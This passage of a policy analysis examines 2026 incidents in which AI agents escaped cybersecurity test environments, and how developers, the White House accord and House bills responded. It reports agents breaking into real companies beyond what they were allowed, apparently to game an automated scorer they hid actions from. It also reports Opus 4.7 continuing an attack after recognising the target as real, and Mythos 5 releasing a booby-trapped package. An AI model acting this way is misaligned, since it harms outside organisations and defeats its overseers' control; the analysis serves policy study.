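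The change may reflect what OpenAI had learned in five weeks of investigation, as it had described its July findings as preliminary. Outside pressure had also grown. METR and Redwood published their own findings on the agents' behaviour the same day. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena two days earlier. OpenAI had little to gain by leaving out what others might soon find, so the August account is only limited evidence of how candid it would be without that scrutiny.

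Outside experts also disagreed about the terms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to "rogue" and "loss of human control" because she thought they obscured the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward in a system that people had directed to hack. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argued that attempts to play the event down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue missed the point. OpenAI's August findings are consistent with both views, since rewarding the wrong behaviour in training can produce a misaligned model.

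### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. It found six runs, in which three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, and published the results on 30 July. All six involved test environments built by Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv that several developers use. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

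Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic also distinguished its case from OpenAI's. It said that it had found the incidents through its own review, that its models had reached the internet by an open path while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, and that its most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real. The press did not always keep to this distinction. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that Claude models "broke out" of the test environment.

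The facts that Anthropic published fit its label unevenly:

- **Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, and it never stopped for that reason.
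- **Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

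The models all had the same unintended internet access but used it differently. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and the scenarios did differ. Even so, the configuration error better explains how the models reached real companies than why Opus 4.7 kept going.

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so accidental access could not have been the cause.

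The victims' evidence did not constrain Anthropic much. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company could probably have kept quiet for some time, which makes its disclosure the most voluntary of the four.

Meta said much less. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, a story in The Information based on unnamed sources, was the first report of the breach. One source said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August and attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", its testing partner, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *6th August 2026*. Reuters (2026) also reported that Meta blamed its testing partner for the error. For National Public Radio, Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external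 firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

The explanation did not satisfy Senator Blunt Rochester. In a letter to Meta, she wrote that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

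Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. One company had the same name as the fictional company in the test, and Gemini got in by guessing a password. It entered the other two with credentials it found in public repositories.

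Google had told the three companies and the authorities, but not the public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google considered an announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular had told every affected developer about the fault in late July. Google then said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, while three competitors disclosed breaches of their own. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reported that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, because Gemini had stopped in all three cases. This is a generous standard, since Gemini stopped only after it had gained access.

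Anthropic and Google also used different tests of misalignment. Google asked whether the model had stopped, while Anthropic put more weight on whether it had pursued its own goal or acted on a false belief about its surroundings. Each company's models passed that company's test, but Anthropic's Opus 4.7 would have failed Google's.

| Developer | Who disclosed first | Cause the developer first named | Later revision |
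|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | Highly capable models, focused on a test, exploited an unknown flaw | On 26 August it added misaligned behaviour, missed warnings and missing monitors |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, on 30 July | A misconfigured test environment; more an operational failure than misalignment | On 31 August it repeated this cause but announced changes to its models; it later reported a fourth incident |
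| Meta | The Information; Meta confirmed on 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular | It promised a full retrospective |
| Google | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed on 18 September | Unintended internet access, and a model that believed its targets were in scope | The September confirmation was its first public account |

None of the four developers blamed misuse. This counts against the suspicion that developers present malfunctions as misuse, but only weakly, because there was no attacker to blame. A looser version of the suspicion is that developers pick, from several true causes, the one furthest from the model. Meta's statement fits this well, Google's fairly well, and Anthropic's only in part, because Anthropic published the evidence against its own label. OpenAI's August account hardly fits at all. Three of the four developers were describing the same fault at the same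 testing firm, so even entirely honest companies would have given similar explanations.

### Two cases with a human user

Developers do use the word "misuse" when a person is involved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude in an espionage campaign. They tried to break into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

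"Misuse" was still the right word, because people had chosen the victims and the purpose. Anthropic also gained most of the advantages described earlier, because in the report the culprit was foreign and Anthropic had caught the intruders.

A lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to what the critics suspect. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company, alleging that its product was defective. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, according to press reports, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that his own misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT had contributed to it. The company cited its terms of use, which bar people under 18 from using the product without a parent's consent.

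"Misuse" has a broader meaning in a court filing than in AI policy, and can cover any use the maker did not intend, including use by a vulnerable person who wishes no harm to anyone else. Defendants tend to plead every defence available at that stage. The filing is therefore good evidence of what a developer will argue when it faces liability, but weaker evidence of what its staff believe about the cause. The misuse argument also needed a user whose conduct OpenAI could blame, and the Hugging Face intrusion had no such user.

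### What "misconfigured test" could do instead

In the three breaches that involved Irregular, blaming misconfiguration gave developers many benefits that blaming misuse could not. It gave Meta an outside party to blame and placed the fault in test equipment that no customer uses. Anthropic added that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Calling an event a testing error may also put it outside the scope of the law. Klonick observes that most existing and proposed rules do not apply to models that developers use internally, and some bills in Congress exclude testing. The problem also looks easier to fix, since engineers can correct a network setting quickly but nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave.

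Misconfiguration by a testing firm is in one respect a weaker excuse than misuse by a hacker, because the firm works for the developer. The developer chose the firm, agreed to run the model without its usual safeguards, and could have checked the logs. Much of the cause was therefore under the developer's control, which is the first premise of the argument that an accident should discredit self-governance. Anthropic more or less accepted this when it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

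In OpenAI's case, critics rather than the company blamed a badly built test. Klonick quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI had run the test in its own environment, so a misconfiguration would have been its own negligence, and it emphasised the previously unknown flaw its models had found. Developers thus favoured test error as an explanation when another company had built the test. This looks strategic, but it could also be because the models at Irregular needed no unusual skill to get online and OpenAI's did.

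The cause developers name also affects which remedy seems to follow. A standard for tests is the natural response to a faulty test, and is roughly what Senator Blunt Rochester asked for. If the model was at fault, a better enclosure is only part of the remedy, and there is a stronger case for letting a public authority clear models.

### Evidence that would separate description from framing

A company can choose an accurate description for strategic reasons, so checking its accuracy does not show why the company chose it. Records that staff made before the company had to explain the incident publicly would be more useful. If Meta's engineers wrote about a network error from the start, the company's statement was a fair summary, but if they were mainly worried about the model's behavior, it left out what they considered important. Alabama's subpoena could in principle obtain such records from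 OpenAI.

Investigators could also rerun a model in the same faulty environment, once with the original instructions and once with a clear list of systems that are off limits. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had been clear. If a model attacked real companies despite the list, the configuration error would be a poor explanation. Running several developers' models through the same faulty test could show whether Gemini stopped and Opus 4.7 continued because the models differed or because the scenarios did.

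Full transcripts would show when each model recognised a real target and how much it did afterwards. Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR would see all of its transcripts and have some access to the models. At the end of August, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described that review as still only planned. When Google confirmed its breaches in September, the public had little evidence beyond Google's own statement that Gemini had stopped in time.

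A company's repairs also suggest what it believes caused an incident, because they cost money. A developer that blamed only a network setting would have little reason to change its models. Anthropic called its incidents operational, but it moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, and it planned to change its models as well as its containment, monitoring and rules for outside testers. It had also written that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal behaviour and needed more training, so it evidently thought the model was part of the problem. In the statement TelecomTalk quoted, Google mentioned only changes made by its testing partner.

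## The White House accord of September 2026: voluntary commitments renewed

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after Google confirmed its breaches, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page agreement on the safety of frontier models. Trump had ordered a voluntary testing scheme in June, and he again chose a voluntary measure over a legal one. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recalled that President Biden had brokered voluntary safety commitments from much the same group of companies in July and September 2023.

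### The text and the missing penalty

The six companies that signed the accord were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* printed most of the text, in which each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December the White House announced dates for these layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date announced on 3 December |
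|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking | A plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work as intended and that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | 31 December 2026 |
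| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The promise on internal controls clearly responds to the summer's incidents. Companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is close to a definition of a model-caused accident, a case the June order left out. The promise also applies during training, so a company could not easily exempt a model by saying it never planned to release it. The wording covers "training and deployment" but does not mention tests, and the breaches at all four developers happened during tests.

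The audits also have a weakness, because the internal team and the outside auditor check whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Before July, OpenAI had monitors that it chose not to run on its hacking tests. An auditor who checked only whether those monitors worked as intended could have passed them. A good auditor might take a broader view, since the companies also promise that their controls will be "robust". But the accord doesn't specify who would decide whether controls meet that standard, a question the libertarian Cato Institute raised in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

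Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. A company that broke its promises would mainly risk its reputation. The Cato Institute describes one possible legal route outside the accord, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, punishes a company for failing to keep a public promise. The FTC would probably need a specific statement that had turned out to be false. It could easily check whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to prove that controls were not "robust". Cato also worries that a president could use such an open-ended arrangement to punish companies with little justification.

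*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The accord's text does not give them that role. The companies agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but each answers to its own board.

### Implementation up to 4 December

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the term he had told federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence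 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary as members too. The group is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

The Force may eventually give the industry more responsibility. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This seems to be a proposal by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and not a decision.

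The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate its AI cases and act as its main contact with the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum, which lists the targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The task force is also meant to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The department's stated concern is therefore mostly misuse, as it was in June.

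Deadlines for the accord itself were first reported on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* carried the White House statement. None of the deadlines had passed by 4 December, so the accord had produced commitments and a timetable but no published audit. The order of the deadlines is awkward because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls being audited. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same statement, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal controls.

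### The industry's own promises since July

Companies had made voluntary promises before the accord. Soon after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other technology companies announced a voluntary AI safety alliance. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

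An embedded evaluator could notice problems that an auditor on a scheduled visit would miss. The accord is less demanding, because it accepts any independent auditor or evaluator, but it extends some form of outside assessment to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It leaves out Amodei's main request, that developers improve their models more slowly.

OpenAI had meanwhile called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Less than three weeks later it signed a document that made nothing mandatory.

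### Pre-emptive self-regulation

The standard economic explanation for promises like these is pre-emptive self-regulation, in which companies raise their own standards so that fewer people will think it worthwhile to fight for a law. (Legal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, is a separate matter.) Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of corporate pollution. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether organising politically is worth the effort, and if they organise, they and the companies compete to influence the law.

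Suppose a law would require six safety measures, each worth $10 million to the public and costing the industry $5 million. Campaigning for the law would cost its supporters $20 million.

- **If the industry does nothing,** the campaign brings the public $60 million of safety for $20 million, so supporters go ahead. The industry ends up paying $30 million.
- **If the industry adopts four measures voluntarily,** the law would add only two, worth $20 million. This no longer exceeds the cost of the campaign, so supporters stay at home, and the industry pays only $20 million.

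The public gets the same net benefit from the voluntary measures as from the law, because it gets $40 million worth of safety and saves the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and his co-authors found conditions under which self-regulation can leave everyone at least as well off, once the costs of political influence are included. They also found that companies cut toxic releases more when conservation groups had more members, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

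An accident makes the campaign cheaper because the public is already following the issue and senators are holding hearings. If the cost falls to $10 million, the industry must adopt five measures to prevent the law. If it falls to zero, the industry must adopt all six and gains nothing by moving first. The theory therefore predicts that a moderate accident will raise voluntary standards, while a severe one may make voluntary action pointless.

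The example also assumes that companies deliver what they promise. If campaigners expect companies to carry out only two of the four measures, they will see $40 million of benefit in the law and keep fighting for it. This gives companies a reason to hire outside auditors, who can make their promises more believable. The same doubt also helps explain why critics of the accord focused on enforcement.

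OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is consistent with the theory if companies want to avoid only certain laws. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps", meaning the controls and audits they had chosen themselves. OpenAI's June blueprint likewise called for a mandatory evaluation that could not block a release. In the example, a company could welcome a law requiring the four measures it had already adopted if this ended the demand for the other two. The law would also impose the same costs on competitors that had promised nothing.

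This explanation fits Anthropic less well. In June it proposed letting the government block a release, which is much closer to the outcome that pre-emptive self-regulation should prevent. Perhaps Anthropic expected its own models to pass more easily than its rivals' models, or doubted that Congress would act. More simply, it may have been willing to accept a limit that also applied to its competitors. The example leaves out this possibility because it treats the industry as a single company. Rivals that privately agree on limits also risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law that set the pace for everyone would reduce that risk.

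The theory thus explains the accord's contents and the White House's interest in it better than it explains every signatory's motives. If the accord was meant to quieten demands for a federal law, it had not done so by December. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report, described several bills and drafts in circulation and Democratic plans to set limits on AI when the party retakes Congress in January.

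### The case for the accord

The accord's obvious advantage is speed. The companies agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, while members of Congress still disagreed in December about what a law should contain. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. But a text that six rivals can sign in a day leaves out whatever any of them would have refused, and the parties needed another nine weeks to announce dates.

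Supporters also cite developers' technical knowledge. Mondaq argues that developers understand their systems in ways that regulators may not, and that detailed legal requirements could soon become obsolete. This is a good reason to let developers design their own controls, but a weaker one to let them judge the results, because a qualified auditor could report to a public authority as easily as to a company's board.

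A related argument is that nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer. The Cato Institute approves of companies' freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing, and companies could use that freedom to try different methods before a law fixed one. But an auditor that depends on its client for work has a reason to be lenient, and METR felt similar pressure in its July inquiry even without a fee. Companies will also learn little from each other's audits if only each company's board sees the results.

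The final issue is competition with China. Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that might slow it down. An opinion article on Common Dreams, which calls for federal licensing, replies that countries solve this kind of problem through agreements with monitoring and enforcement. It suggests that inspectors could verify such a deal because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories. A deal would require Beijing's consent, and after his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump agreed only to a channel for discussing AI incidents. Still, competition with China is a much stronger argument against licensing, which could delay a release for months, than against mandatory audits. The signatories have already agreed to audits and evidently consider them manageable.

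### Objections from the Senate and Public Citizen

The day after the signing, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", which dealt partly with the Hugging Face intrusion. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the pledge unenforceable because companies could stop being "morally bound". Defenders of the pledge can cite the FTC's power to act on broken promises, but the FTC has discretion over whether to use it, and its chairman helps lead a Force within an administration that prefers not to regulate.

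Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, which would give victims a remedy that the accord lacks. But liability usually applies only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe. Liability and the accord could work together, since audit reports might help a court decide whether a developer had been reckless or had faced a problem it could not have foreseen.

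Chris Painter, METR's president, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Auditors under the accord report to a board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings. The risk of exposing security weaknesses could justify leaving some details out, as METR's report on OpenAI did, but it hardly justifies keeping an entire audit private.

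Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, argued that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure and urged Congress to move faster. The accord does not prevent legislation, and the signatories explicitly left that option open. But it gives opponents of a law a reason to wait for the audit results. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

The advocacy group Public Citizen had criticised the July alliance more broadly in the summer. In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, its policy director J.B. Branch said the Hugging Face intrusion should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". He called for mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and regulators who could remove dangerous systems. The strongest reply is that voluntary programmes can be demanding, as the American nuclear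 industry's own safety institute became after the Three Mile Island accident. But that institute worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut a plant, and the accord gives no federal agency the power to withdraw a frontier model on safety grounds. The companies later promised independent audits, but without the legal duty Branch wanted.

### Below the lowest step

The accord falls just short of the first step on the five-step scale, reporting and audit duties, which is the weakest possible replacement for self-governance. It provides for outside audits, but the company chooses the auditor, no public authority has a right to the findings, and a company that backs out breaks no law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* rightly calls it a self-regulatory framework. The accord would reach the first step if Congress made the audits compulsory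 and gave a public authority the results.

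## The bills in Congress, tested against the July incident

By the time the six companies signed the accord in September, members of the House had introduced bills that would turn some of its promises into legal duties. Congress had passed none of them by 4 December 2026. Three bills are detailed enough to test against the Hugging Face intrusion. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report incidents and accept outside assessment. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government order a shutdown after an incident. The American AI Security Act would require a government review before release.

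We assume that each bill had been fully in force since the spring and that OpenAI's research model had used enough computing power to qualify. We then check whether the bill would have covered the intrusion, whether OpenAI would have had to report it, and whether the government could have stopped the model.

### Drafts older than the disclosure

Representatives introduced the first two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models as the attackers. The date for the FRONTIER Act comes from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks congressional records, and the date for the Kill Switch Act comes from the U.S. House's official record. The timing made both bills look like responses to the incident. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a press account on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, reported that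 Lieu, a Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had acted "in light of" OpenAI's admission.

Drafting of both bills had begun earlier. The print of the Kill Switch Act is stamped 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents and a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated for comment. That draft is stamped 2 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put it at 269 pages and dated its release to 4 June. One admiring commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject.

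The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the shorter bill, from the office of its sponsor Rep. Lori Trahan, has the date 21 July in its file name, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. It already lists loss of control as a reportable incident and describes the emergency orders, so the sponsors had almost certainly decided on both before they heard OpenAI's news. The incident may have hastened the introduction of the two bills, but the approaching August recess could also explain the date.

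The July incident's influence is easier to see in what lawmakers did next. On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued on television that the "AI Kill Switch" bill had become urgent because models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He also pushed for a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, in September. That month Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Gottheimer's office described its purpose as helping businesses and federal agencies find dangerous agents inside their own networks (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue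 AI Agents*, 2026), which would help potential victims more than it would restrain developers.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier before it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | Publish a report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents |
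| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

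OpenAI almost certainly belongs in the top tier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. A developer could still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February, but would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. It would also have to follow its framework or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Under the bill, an auditor would have examined whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to the research model, and the Attorney General could have taken the question to court.

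Large developers would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, by filing a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and paying a fee. This resembles licensing, but the Under Secretary could not reject a registration.

### Was the intrusion a "critical safety incident"?

The duty to report applies to four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training. OpenAI did not list weights among what the agents took from Hugging Face. The agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster might qualify if the cluster held any weights.

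The bill also covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk occurs. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The July incident fits the conduct described in the definition, which includes a cyberattack by a model "with no meaningful human oversight". But the intrusion injured nobody, and the damage to a few companies' systems was almost certainly far below $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the total.

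A model's deception of its developer is also reportable, but only if it aims to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior" is exempt. Without that exemption, a researcher testing whether a model would lie might have to file a report every time it did. The exemption would probably not have applied to OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the deception clause doesn't cover the July incident anyway, because the agents were mostly hiding their actions from the automated scorer and not from people.

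The remaining clause, "loss of control of such model", fits the incident best. The agents left their enclosure and attacked a company that no person had told them to attack, for days before OpenAI realised. This clause has no damage threshold and no exception for evaluations. Courts usually assume that lawmakers who write an exception into one clause and omit it from the next did so deliberately. The clause also covers unreleased models, because a developer's report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

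The bill doesn't define loss of control or require the Under Secretary to define it by regulation. OpenAI could argue that it had control throughout, since it could have switched off the test at any moment and did so on 20 July. A regulator would answer that being able to switch off a test is of little use when the company doesn't know it needs to. The regulator has the better argument, but the bill leaves the question to be settled case by case.

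### The reporting deadline

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the breach, the deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI had made the incident public by then, so the requirement would have added very little.

The duty to report would have been much more useful if its deadline had run from an earlier point. If what responders learned from the alert of 27 June was enough to trigger the duty, OpenAI would have owed the government a report by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An official who read it might have asked why the test was still running. But the on-call staff had decided that the test could continue, so they probably would not have seen a reason to alert the government. The bill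 would therefore have worked best if OpenAI had been better at recognising the problem itself.

The reports would be confidential, but Congress and the president would receive an annual summary with the names removed, starting in January 2028. The argument that an accident discredits self-governance depends on the public learning of it, and this part of the bill would inform officials instead. Victims could still speak publicly and could use the same channel to alert the government.

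### Independent verification organisations

The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and repairs keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The IVO would report at least every six months, and would also assess models that the developer uses only internally.

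This would have filled some of the gaps in the METR and Redwood inquiry, notably on OpenAI's safeguards. An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the version that officials read. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment.

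It is less certain that an IVO would have prevented the intrusion. An assessor looking for catastrophic risk might have agreed with OpenAI that other work needed monitoring more than the hacking tests did. No clause directly requires a developer to follow an IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrections. The developer would have 14 days to explain its plans, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether they were adequate.

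The developer would also choose its IVO from among the licensed ones, which raises the familiar worry that it would pick a lenient one. To counter this, the bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and an IVO can lose its license if a model it has verified turns out to be too dangerous. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

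If the bill had become law the day it was introduced and the Under Secretary had taken the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, no developer would have needed an IVO before January 2028.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development and internal use, so OpenAI could not have avoided one by saying it never planned to release the research model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

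An order depends on risk, not on harm already done, so the damage at Hugging Face would not settle whether one was justified. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this is broad, since a risk can be present for years without a disaster being near. In July the Secretary could have argued that agents able to gain administrator access at a well-known company in 13 hours might do $1 billion of damage to their next target. OpenAI would have replied that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to destroy anything. A court would consider only whether the Secretary's decision was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that favours the government.

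Timing would have been the bigger obstacle. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on the day it discovered its role. An order could at most have made OpenAI's pauses compulsory and given officials a say in when to lift them. That would still have mattered, because OpenAI decided for itself when to restart.

Developers would also benefit, because emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who might now improvise with other powers would have to give reasons, offer a hearing and defend the order in court.

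### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act works through the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". Once the department found that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

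The bill describes loss of control more fully than the FRONTIER Act does. Its description covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and it requires no minimum damage. Breaking into Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked fits that description well. A separate clause covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, which are much lower thresholds than the FRONTIER Act's.

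But a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion. ExploitGym was a structured test in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover anything its agents did during the test.

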